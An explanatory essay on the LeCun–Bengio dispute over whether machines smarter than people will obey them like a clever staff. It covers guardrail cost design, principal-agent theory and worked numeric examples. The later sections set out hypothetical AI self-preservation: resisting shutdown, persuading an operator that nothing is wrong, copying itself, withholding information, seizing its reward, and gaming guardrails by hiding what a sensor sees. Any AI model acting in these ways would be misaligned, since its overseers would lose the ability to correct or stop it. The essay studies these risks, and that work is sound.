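# LeCun's comparison of future AI to a staff smarter than its manager, and Bengio's reply about wrong goals and self-preservation

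## What did LeCun and Bengio say, and when?

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who, with Geoffrey Hinton, did much of the founding work on deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks that underlies nearly all of today's AI. The three won the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalled that some fifteen years earlier the three had tried to rekindle interest in neural networks and had given them the name "deep learning". LeCun still calls Bengio a friend, but since 2023 the two have disagreed in public about whether people would be in danger from machines more intelligent than themselves.

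Both men expect AI smarter than people to exist, but they disagree about how people will relate to it. LeCun says people will relate to it as a manager relates to smarter employees. Bengio's objection has two parts. The first is goal misspecification, in which the goal a machine gets from instructions or training differs from what its makers or users want. The second is the self-preservation subgoal, in which a machine may try to stay in operation because that helps it reach some other goal, rather than because it values its own existence.

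The argument began over large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. LLMs learn to predict text and usually get further training to follow instructions. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Economists use "agent" in an older sense, for whoever carries out a task that someone else, the principal, delegates. The two may have different interests and knowledge. In this sense, a brilliant employee is the manager's agent, so the staff analogy can be compared with what economists know about delegation.

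Each man also has his own design in mind. LeCun proposes objective-driven AI, a system that acts only by planning to fulfil a goal people give it. Every plan must satisfy constraints called guardrails, whatever the task. To plan, the system needs a world model, which predicts the results of its possible actions. LeCun said at a 2025 Davos session, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, that today's systems lack such a model. Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, and Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* lists him as working on "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own in the world.

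### The analogy before the debate

LeCun was using the staff comparison at least a month before he faced Bengio on stage. In spring 2023 the French magazine *Le Point* put him on a video call with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and an English text of the conversation was circulating by 18 May. Grallet and Pons (2023), in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, asked whether ChatGPT was dangerous for democracy. LeCun first discussed open-source software and product certification. He then said that if everyone has an intelligent agent under their control, it is like everybody having "a staff of people working for them that are smarter than them", and that people should feel empowered by this, not threatened. He added that as a manager in industry and as a professor he had tried to work only with people smarter than himself, and he recommended this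 as a path to success.

In this version, LeCun asks his listener to imagine agents that are under their users' control, and then describes how good life with them would be. Someone who doubts that users would have this control can accept everything else he said. The comparison to a smarter staff does address a different worry, that it must be bad to be less clever than those around you, since plenty of managers know that it need not be.

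Harari's first objection was about loyalty. He asked who would control the agents, and described an assistant that serves its user well 95% of the time, earns deep trust, and occasionally nudges the user's political views in a direction its builders chose. LeCun granted that ill-intentioned people in control of such systems could do very bad things. As a remedy, he wanted future systems to be open and built like Wikipedia, with huge numbers of people contributing to them and vetting them.

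Later in the conversation, Harari made an argument close to the one Bengio would make in June. He said Facebook's algorithms had been given the goal of maximizing traffic and had discovered for themselves that hatred increases engagement, though no manager had intended it. LeCun replied that this was a fair picture of the company around 2015, but that Facebook had since measured the effects, found that users were unhappy and completely changed the ranking. This was a real case of goal misspecification, and LeCun's answer was to correct the system afterwards. That works as long as people can still change the system and the damage can be undone. Harari doubted that the damage could be undone, because you could not un-elect a president.

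In mid-June, about a week before the debate, LeCun used the image again at the Viva Tech fair in Paris. According to *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023), a CNBC report, he said that everyone would have an AI assistant, and compared it to a staff for daily life "that is smarter than yourself". He added that developers need to make these systems "controllable and basically subservient to humans", turning what had been a condition in *Le Point* into a design requirement. He seems to have had little doubt that engineers would meet it. At a Meta press event that same week, he called it "just preposterous" that people might stumble into building a superintelligence that escapes their control, Kahn reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (2023).

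### What each man said going in

LeCun and Bengio debated each other on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a series in which two teams argue over a motion and the audience votes before and after. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The moderator used "existential" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, meaning a threat of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

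Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four debaters separately before they went on stage and published the transcripts in *The Hub*, a Canadian outlet (Griffiths, 2023). These interviews are the best evidence of what each debater meant to argue, because the transcripts give full sentences and name the speaker.

LeCun told the audience that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", comparable to making jet engines safe. He said machines would lack the human drive to dominate, because people would "build machines to be subservient to us". The word "staff" does not come up. He said he had a potential solution that nobody had built yet, "so we don't know if it works". He ended the same answer by saying that he had a solution and so was not worried.

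When Griffiths asked Bengio for the one thing listeners should take away, he named misuse. Once very powerful AI is easy to get, he said, people with bad intentions or a poor understanding of it will give it instructions that end in catastrophe. He raised self-preservation later, when Griffiths asked why an AI would want to harm anyone. For almost any goal, Bengio answered, "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation". He added that it is very hard to get a machine to do what people intend. They can write something down, but "there's going to be a mismatch".

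Bengio said that all earlier technologies were "by construction, subservient to humanity", because they could not think for themselves, and that this was now changing. "Subservient" was also LeCun's word. Bengio was not replying to him here, but this is the closest overlap between the two interviews. LeCun treats subservience as a property that engineers will build into the machine, while Bengio saw it as one that earlier tools had automatically and thinking machines may lack.

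LeCun slightly misunderstood the position of his opponent, Bengio. He told Griffiths that Bengio was more concerned with immediate threats than with a machine taking over the world, and Griffiths replied that they would leave the takeover scenario to Tegmark. In his interview, Bengio discusses both immediate threats and a takeover.

### On stage

Each debater had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and closing statements. The organisers released the audio a week later as Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023), which runs to an hour and a half. For the wording of the exchange, the written evidence is much thinner than for the interviews. The fullest account is a machine-made summary of the video, Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. It often leaves out who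 is speaking, turns LeCun into "John Lacun", and includes the claim that "nuclear-powered AI" exists in certain countries. (LeCun had talked about nuclear-powered cars in his interview, which may be where that comes from.)

In that summary, what appears to be LeCun's closing statement includes the claim that AI will be subservient to humans and empower them. The word "staff" doesn't appear, but the summary is too loose to rule out that he used it. He had compared AI to a staff in Paris the week before, so it would not be surprising if he did so again that evening. **It is unconfirmed whether he made the comparison to the Toronto audience.** The broader claim, that machines smarter than people will serve them, is much better attested because it matches what he told Griffiths beforehand.

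In his opening statement, LeCun described objective-driven AI and suggested giving such systems something like emotions, such as empathy, to make them easier to control. Bengio, who seems to have spoken next, argued that the brain is a machine, that people may build machines that match it within years or decades, and that machines with self-preservation goals could leave humans without control of their own future. In the discussion, someone, very likely Bengio, said that programming a computer to do what people intend is an open problem.

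Bengio answered LeCun most directly in the rebuttals. LeCun had just described building AI step by step, starting with a system about as smart as a mouse and checking that it behaves before going further. Bengio replied that LeCun's proposed solutions to the safety problem implied there was a problem to fix. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him telling LeCun that this "means you believe we need to build safe AI".

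Bengio's argument is a reply to LeCun's general confidence that engineers will make the machines safe. Neither the quotations nor the summary show him addressing the staff analogy directly. His argument still applies to it, because he challenges the assumption that the staff will do what the manager wants.

The rebuttal also shows that much of the debate depended on what people meant by "threat", so two people could agree on how hard the technical problem is and still vote differently on the motion. LeCun saw no existential threat because he expected engineers to deal with the danger. "If they are not safe, we won't build them in the first place," he said on stage, as quoted by Erez Firt of the University of Haifa in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*. Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would do the engineering.

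### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed after the closing statements. Griffiths tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket.

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first gave the final figure as 61% in favour, but a commenter pointed out that the organisers had updated their page to 64% for and 36% against. The organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now shows a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, written the week after, gives a four-point swing, probably because of rounding.

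We can infer very little about the arguments from this shift. The number of people who returned a ballot is unknown. If a thousand did, and they were a random sample of the hall, the margin of error on 64% would be about three points in either direction, as large as the whole swing. People who answer an email after a debate are also unlikely to be a random sample.

The winning side made two different cases, so even a large and well-measured swing would not have shown what people thought of the staff analogy. Mitchell held that superhuman AI was too remote to worry about, while LeCun thought it was coming and would obey. Someone who moved to "no" because of Mitchell did not need an opinion on whether a superhuman machine would make a good employee. The motion also made the result harder to interpret. At one point Tegmark said that his side was only arguing that the risk was not zero, while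 LeCun called it negligible, and a negligible risk can still be above zero.

Von Wendt's post originally reported that Bengio had put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50% that evening. Bengio corrected this in the comments, saying that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop.

### Later versions

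LeCun kept using the analogy after the debate. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, he said of future AI systems that "we're going to be their boss". At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he described a future in which everyone manages intelligent machines. He and Bengio also argued in public that month about machines' goals.

In every version of the comparison, the machines are smarter than the people who give them orders. It always applied to everyone, since the *Le Point* version already gave each person a staff. In 2023 LeCun talked mostly about the employees and how pleasant it is to have clever ones. By 2025 he was emphasizing that people would be the boss, which is a stronger claim because you can have gifted people around you without having authority over them. He also presented users' control over their agents as something to imagine in May 2023, but as a forecast two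 years later. Nothing in the comparison is a reason to expect the staff to obey, so the forecast depends on LeCun's separate views about where the desire to dominate comes from and how engineers can design a machine's goals.

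## Why does LeCun expect machines smarter than us to obey?

LeCun has given his reasons for expecting obedience piecemeal, in interviews and lecture slides. Put together, they make a short argument:

1. Intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate.
2. That wish is a product of evolution in social species such as ours.
3. People choose which drives to build into a machine, and they have no reason to choose that one.
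4. So people can build machines that are smarter than they are and still subservient.

The staff analogy illustrates the first premise, since most workplaces have people who are smarter than the boss and have no plans to take over. LeCun similarly told Griffiths that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead, and cited international politics as evidence. But the analogy assumes the third premise and the conclusion, because a staff already works for its manager.

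LeCun supports the second premise with examples from other primates. He told Griffiths that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies and want to dominate, while orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he added wolves to the first group. He said that orangutans are almost as smart as people but are not a social species, and that a desire to dominate exists only if evolution or an engineer hardwires it.

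The staff analogy fits this premise badly, because human employees belong to a hierarchical species and some of them want the manager's job. LeCun also says that social species have a drive to submit as well as a drive to dominate, and a machine without the drive to dominate might well lack the drive to submit. Orangutans, for example, lack both. Even if the first two premises are right, someone still has to build obedience into the machine.

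The premises also leave out indifference. On the podcast, LeCun discussed the worry that smarter machines might eliminate people simply because they don't care about them. He called it preposterous, saying that AI would not be a competing species and would not want to dominate. His reply only addresses rivalry. Tegmark, Bengio's debating partner, had given Griffiths the example of people who cut down rainforest for money and drove species extinct as a by-product, with no wish to dominate them. To deal with this case, LeCun needs machines whose goals take people into account, which his own design is meant to provide.

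### How objective-driven AI chooses an action

LeCun proposed the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and included it in lecture slides a month after the debate (LeCun, 2023). *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides from a Harvard lecture, explains it in more detail (LeCun, 2024).

A person gives the system a goal, and a perception module estimates the current state of the world. For each sequence of actions the system considers, its world model predicts the state after each action. A task cost measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs apply to every predicted state, so a plan that reaches the goal can still have a high total cost because of the states it passes through. The system searches for the plan with the lowest total cost and carries it out.

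LeCun presents this as a diagram. In symbols, if s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states, T is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost, then

C(plan) = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

and the system picks the plan with the smallest C. LeCun points out that this is identical to model predictive control, an established method in control engineering, so the planning step is not speculative. The ambitious parts are a world model that the machine learns for itself and guardrails broad enough for a general assistant. Long tasks also need planning at several levels. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, and the level below works out how to get a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level.

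According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, LeCun suggested in 2025 that a robot should have a guardrail against swinging its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a household robot must put a knife in a drawer three metres away, with a child standing in between, and each of its possible plans has two steps. Let the task cost be the number of metres left to the drawer when the plan ends. Let the guardrail cost be 10 for each step in which the blade passes within reach of a person, and 0 otherwise.

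| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost, step 1 | Guardrail cost, step 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight past the child | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Walk round the table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still and wait | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the robot's only objective were its task, it would go straight past the child, but the guardrail makes it walk round the table. The robot doesn't need to feel affection for the child or fear punishment to do this, which is roughly what LeCun means when he calls such systems safe by construction.

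The result depends on the numbers, though. If the designers had set the guardrail cost at 0.5, the system would again choose the direct route, at a cost of 0.5 rather than 1. They could avoid this by making the guardrail a veto, equivalent to an infinite cost. LeCun's wording allows either reading. His slides treat guardrails as costs that the system minimises along with the task cost, but in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said the system can only accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails".

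Uncertainty complicates both versions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the child runs round the table into the robot's path. LeCun's slides allow planning for either the average or the worst case. The detour's average cost is now 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, which is still the lowest, so a robot planning for the average takes it. The detour's worst-case cost is 11, so a robot planning for the worst case stands still. A strict veto on any possible harm would rule out nearly every movement with a knife, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

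LLMs work differently, and LeCun told Griffiths that they are "intrinsically unsafe". An LLM's goal comes from its prompt, which LeCun described to Thompson as a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on the model's training. An LLM also produces its answer one token (roughly a word) at a time. LeCun's Harvard slides calculate that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

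The calculation treats errors as independent and assumes that a model can never go back and fix one. AI's later success in mathematics counts against it, since such errors should pile up in a long proof. In *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) himself asks why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table. His complaint about weak specification doesn't depend on the formula. His point at the lecture that it "might be dangerous" to act without being able to predict the consequences, reported by Brown University (2026), doesn't depend on it either.

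### The turbojet comparison

LeCun does not expect engineers to get the guardrails right on the first try. He told Griffiths that asking for safe human-level AI in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expects engineers to reach superintelligence gradually. They would start with much less intelligent systems, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where they can turn them off, and then make them smarter.

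On the podcast, LeCun imagined starting with machines as smart as a cat or a parrot. He said nobody found a general principle that makes turbojets safe; it took decades of fine-tuning. He expected that some guardrails would be wrong, the machine would do something unexpected, and engineers would correct it. He called it "ridiculous" to think that one slight mistake would kill everyone.

Most engineering works this way, and early tests would surely catch many faults. But a planner, unlike a turbojet, searches for the plan that best meets its objectives as written, even if that plan exploits a gap in them, and it gets better at this as it gets smarter. A guardrail that holds at cat level has been tested only against the plans a cat-level system can find.

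LeCun also compared the risk of AI to that of flying, telling Thompson that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. The aviation figure is based on a long history of flights, and his AI design has no comparable history. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance already needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots pose only a tiny risk of major harm. His answer doesn't address general assistants that are smarter than their users, which the comparison was meant to reassure people about.

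LeCun's fallback argument is that people will stop building AI if it proves impossible to make safe. He reminded Griffiths of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. But Tegmark said in the same set of interviews that companies under commercial pressure had connected powerful AI systems to the internet and taught them to code, although thinkers had long advised against both.

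### What LeCun and his colleagues have built since 2023

When Bengio replied to LeCun, LeCun's design existed only on paper. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His April 2026 slides list several working world models. One is V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Researchers have used it to plan a robot's actions. Another, DINO-WM, predicts the results of candidate actions and searches for a sequence that reaches a target state.

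These systems carry out part of the procedure in the kitchen example, but in LeCun's diagram of DINO-WM, the only cost is the distance between the predicted state and the target. His slides show guardrails as part of the general design, which he still calls a long-term vision, and he lists no experimental results about them.

Progress on world models is mixed. Tech Times reported in June that preprints from LeCun's own circle showed current models to be brittle. In late October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*). Better prediction would help with safety, since a guardrail can only penalise harm that the world model foresees, but engineers would still have to decide what to penalise.

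### Byrnes's objection

The rule about the knife is fairly easy to state, but LeCun's two main guardrails, subservience and empathy, are much harder to turn into a number. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the design could lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if somebody works out what to write in the cost function. Byrnes works on this problem full-time and says that nobody has solved it.

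In the 2022 paper, LeCun puts the machine's fixed drives in a module called the intrinsic cost. He suggests that the machine might feel good when people praise it or when it perceives joy in those nearby, and bad when it perceives their pain. He gives no code for this, so Byrnes sketches a plausible version. People watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is feeling joy. A neural network learns to reproduce the scores, and engineers then freeze and install it.

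Byrnes then imagines a machine that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it deliriously. It would get top scores for company, joy and praise, and no pain would count against it. He presents this only as a possibility. He worries that a planner looking for high scores will tend to find situations where the scores are wrong, and that these may be nothing like the frames people labelled.

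The kitchen robot has the same weakness if its guardrail detects people through the camera. It could turn the camera to the wall and go straight past the child for a total cost of 0, which is lower than the cost of the detour. A commenter told Byrnes that LeCun's cost module would take the world model's internal representation as input, not raw images. This would help, because the robot could still represent a child it cannot see. Byrnes granted that it might ease one of the problems, but people would then have to label the machine's internal representations, which could be much harder than labelling video. Those representations also change as the machine learns, while the cost module has to stay fixed.

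LeCun's later remarks partly answer this, though he was not addressing Byrnes. His Harvard slides list learning the costs among the problems to solve. In 2025 he told Thompson that designing objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem" but is feasible. In the slides, he also compares the task to law-making, which people already use to set objectives for "human and superhuman entities". These presumably include companies, which mostly obey the law but also pay people to find loopholes in it.

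LeCun gave another answer in August 2025, after Hinton said that permanent subservience won't work and that machines should care for people as a mother cares for a child. LeCun replied that guardrails would be the machine's equivalent of the instincts that evolution has hardwired into parents. Byrnes agrees that human kindness makes a solution likely in principle, but he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the machine.

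### A loyal staff with a bad employer

Even if engineers learn to make machines obey, the machines could cause harm by doing exactly what their employer asks. Tegmark told Griffiths that some people would order an obedient superintelligent AI to kill as many others as possible, and said the problem in that case is "the human being unaligned". Bengio had made misuse his main point, and Harari had worried about assistants loyal to the company that built them.

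On the podcast, LeCun proposed one guardrail to obey humans and another to disobey when obeying would hurt other humans, "within limits". Whoever controls the code can still change guardrails that are fixed for the machine. LeCun wants the leading systems to be open source, with a shared minimum set of guardrails, but he did not explain what would stop a malicious owner from removing them.

His main reply is that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He told Griffiths that social networks already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. On the podcast he said that if a foreign government's AI tried to manipulate American voters, each voter's own assistant would block it like spam. If a machine goes rogue, he says, "my smart AI police" will deal with it.

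The reply is convincing for spam, where the defender sees every message first and missing a few does little harm. It is weaker where one success does enormous damage, as with a biological weapon. LeCun said in 2024 that LLMs gave would-be attackers little beyond what a search engine offers, because building a weapon takes practical expertise that instructions don't supply. But he was talking about the models of the time, and a staff smarter than its employer would supply much of the missing expertise.

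LeCun shares Harari's worry about companies. He told Thompson that the biggest risk, at least in the short term, is that a handful of companies' assistants will mediate everything people see online. His remedy is open source, which would let people choose among many assistants, as they do among newspapers. But open source also makes assistants available to people who would use them maliciously.

The argument then depends on the good people's machines being both stronger and obedient. Byrnes points out that researchers could learn to build powerful machines, and even publish the method, before anyone knows how to make them friendly. In that case, there would be no friendly machines to police the dangerous ones.

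## Why does Bengio think wrong goals and self-preservation undo the analogy?

Bengio's argument applies even to a machine with no drive to dominate anyone. In his interview before the debate, he told Griffiths that a machine with almost any goal has to survive until it reaches that goal. To survive, it may need to control its surroundings, including people, so it may need "to please us, to fool us". He added that the mismatch between what people ask for and what they intend can itself lead to self-preservation. LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't answer this, because a machine can adopt self-preservation as a step in a plan even if neither evolution nor an engineer gave it that drive.

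Bengio cited research on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and economics, including "the most recent Nobel Prize", as evidence for the mismatch. He didn't name the prize, but he probably meant the one Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared in 2016 for contract theory, the study of how one party can get another to act as agreed. The latest economics prize at the time was for work on banks and financial crises, which doesn't fit. A year after the debate, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that it is "generally intractable" to draft a contract that constrains an agent as intended, whether the agent is a person, a company or an AI.

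Economists have studied the relationship between managers and capable staff for decades because it often goes wrong, so it is an awkward one for LeCun to offer as reassurance.

### Paying for the wrong thing

No contract between a principal and an agent, such as a manager and an employee, covers everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that people who design goals for machines face the same problem. Nobody can foresee every situation, thinking through the foreseeable ones takes a lot of effort, and some of what people care about is impossible to measure or describe. They conclude that goal misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

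One of their examples comes from Holmström's work with Paul Milgrom on employees who have several tasks, only some of which can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a flat salary. In another example, a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing.

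Suppose an assistant has 10 hours. It spends m of them on output the manager can measure and s on care she can't measure, such as checking for errors. The work's true value is m × s, but the manager rewards only m.

| Who splits the time | Output, care | Value with 10 hours | Value with 100 hours, same proportions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager, if she could | 5, 5 | 25 | 2,500 |
| A decent employee | 7, 3 | 21 | 2,100 |
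| A pure maximiser of output | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the flawed contract, the manager loses little with the decent employee, who does some careful work that nobody pays for, but she loses everything with the maximiser. Giving the maximiser ten times the capacity increases the loss from 25 to 2,500.

This result depends heavily on multiplying m by s, which makes output worthless without any care. If the true value were m + s, all three would produce 10 and the wrong goal would do no harm.

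Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out more general conditions under which a wrong goal is ruinous. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one feature indefinitely means lowering another. They also assume that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that at least one unmentioned feature can fall very low. Under these conditions, a machine that keeps optimising its goal eventually leaves the person worse off, and there is no limit to how much worse.

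Their example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. No feature can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the system will end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The wrong goal does damage even though the true value is a simple sum, because each further unit of revenue takes more of the users' limited attention than the last.

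In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of this example, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. This complicates LeCun's plan to test systems at each stage, because an early test might take place while a wrong goal is still producing benefits.

The theorem only covers a machine that pursues a fixed goal as far as it will go. Many real systems stop well before that, and the theorem gives no reason to expect disaster from them. It therefore doesn't establish the broader claim Bengio made to the World Economic Forum (2026) in April 2026, that for theoretical reasons "we can almost be sure" that neural networks won't behave well.

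LeCun would add guardrails, and Bengio's 2024 essay addresses these too. Suppose people give an AI a main goal G and an approximate safety specification S, presumably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach G under every reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search harder and is likely to find a plan that fits the wording of S but not its purpose, much as corporate lawyers do with the law. The danger is therefore greater for hard tasks, which are the main reason to want a staff smarter than yourself.

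### Why staying switched on is useful

Suppose a machine's goal gives 10 points for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the machine off before it finishes. If it allows the shutdown, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up 1 point, it scores 9, so a planner that counts only the task will prevent it. If it had to give up 3 points, it would score 7, so it would allow the shutdown.

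Resisting shutdown is worthwhile for a machine whenever the chance of shutdown times the value of its task is greater than the loss from resisting. This holds whatever the task is, and the machine doesn't need to fear death, so Bengio can say "almost any goal". But the risk of shutdown is only a reason to resist, and a large enough loss outweighs it.

Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. LeCun and Bengio had already argued about it in 2019, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, after LeCun posted an opinion piece telling people not to fear the Terminator. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. TurnTrout, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complained that the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking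 power is the best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek it. This seems right given the formula above, since the answer changes with the cost of resisting. A smarter machine would presumably find easier ways to resist.

A guardrail can reverse the choice. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 5, preventing shutdown that way scores only 4, and the machine complies. But if it could persuade the operator that nothing is wrong, and doing so lowered its score by 1.5, it would score 8.5, still more than the 8 for complying. Raising the penalty for touching the switch would make no difference. The guardrail would also have to cover persuasion, copying the program to another computer, and withholding information that would make the operator reach for the switch.

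Another option is to compensate the machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may need to do this to get a highly strategic machine to give up its old goal, as firms do when they renegotiate a contract. If shutdown also scored 10, the machine would have no reason to resist it. But it could then provoke someone into switching it off and score 10 without doing any work.

Making the machine uncertain about its goal looks more promising. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research on machines that treat the goal as something to estimate, which gives them a reason to value human input. Suppose the machine assigns an 80% chance that finishing the task is worth 10 to people and a 20% chance that it does harm, worth −20. It also assumes that the operator can tell which is true and will use the off switch only to prevent harm. Leaving the switch working scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. Blocking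 it, which subtracts 1, scores 8 − 4 − 1 = 3, so the machine accepts shutdown.

The AI allows shutdown only because it thinks the operator knows something it doesn't. If it becomes certain that the task is worth 10 but still expects a 20% chance of shutdown, it will treat any use of the switch as a mistake, and resisting will again score 9, compared with 8 for allowing shutdown. In LeCun's analogy, the staff are smarter than the person holding the switch, so they may often have grounds to think they know better.

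Self-preservation could arise in other ways too. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio described systems that cheat by taking control of their own reward and then do anything to keep receiving it. Someone could also program a survival goal on purpose, as he warned in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published two days after the debate.

### What keeps human staff in line

Employees also have reasons to protect their jobs, yet few sabotage the manager's power to fire them. One difference is that a dismissed employee still has a family, savings and perhaps another job to go to, while a machine with a single goal has nothing besides that goal.

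Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to another difference. They imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. She walks round a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't cover vases, while a robot with the same incentive ignores it. Law and custom fill the gaps in the worker's contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she might also feel guilty or incompetent.

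Machines don't need some of these supports. An employee has interests of her own, and her wages help align them with the firm's, whereas a machine in principle has only the goal its designers give it. If that goal were perfectly specified, the machine would be more loyal than any employee, and LeCun's case would be stronger than the staff analogy suggests. But a machine pursuing a goal other than the intended one has a conflict of interest with its makers.

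Law and reputation restrain those who have something to lose. A court can fine the company that runs an AI, but the fine affects the AI's choices only if the AI's goal takes fines into account. Even then, the fine may not be enough to deter it. Bengio notes that companies will pollute and pay the fine if this is more profitable than obeying the law.

Shared norms are a harder case. LLMs learn from huge amounts of human writing, and an LLM would probably advise someone carrying boxes to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, writing before ChatGPT, argued that the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients consider it sacred. They therefore wanted machines that could consult a community's norms as people do, instead of a fixed list installed by designers. Today's models can do much of this,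 but they may not follow the norms they know.

Bengio's argument depends more on unequal power than on differing goals. He says that differences in goals between people rarely end in disaster because most people have comparable intellects, and because many weaker people can join forces against a stronger one. In 2024 he added that deals hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. A dishonest accountant has to get past auditors who are about as clever as he is. LeCun would use other AIs as auditors, which helps if they are both capable and trustworthy.

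A manager can also replace an employee, and software should be easier to replace, but Bengio's FAQ lists several things that could make replacing an AI harder. An AI could gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, software is easy to copy, and people who depend on the AI's services might oppose unplugging it.

A manager who no longer understands what the staff are doing can keep the right to decide but lose the ability to carry out decisions in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these formal and real authority, a distinction they borrow from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

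Geoffrey Hinton's version of the staff analogy illustrates this. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, he imagined a dim chief executive, probably the son of the previous one, with a very clever assistant who makes all his ideas work. The chief executive feels in control, and in the good scenario everyone is happy. He is the boss in the bad scenario too, as LeCun forecasts people will be, but his assistant starts to wonder why the company needs him.

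### Wouldn't a smarter machine know what we meant?

In Video Highlight's summary, Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's debating partner, calls it a fallacy to imagine a machine that outdoes people at everything but lacks the common sense to understand its instructions. If people told such a machine to fix climate change, it would understand that they also wanted to avoid extinction.

Bengio had used nearly the same example a month earlier. In his essay on rogue AI, a machine told to fix the climate designs a virus that decimates humanity, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm. Mitchell counters this version with the good point that a machine able to design such a virus would probably also know that its makers would object.

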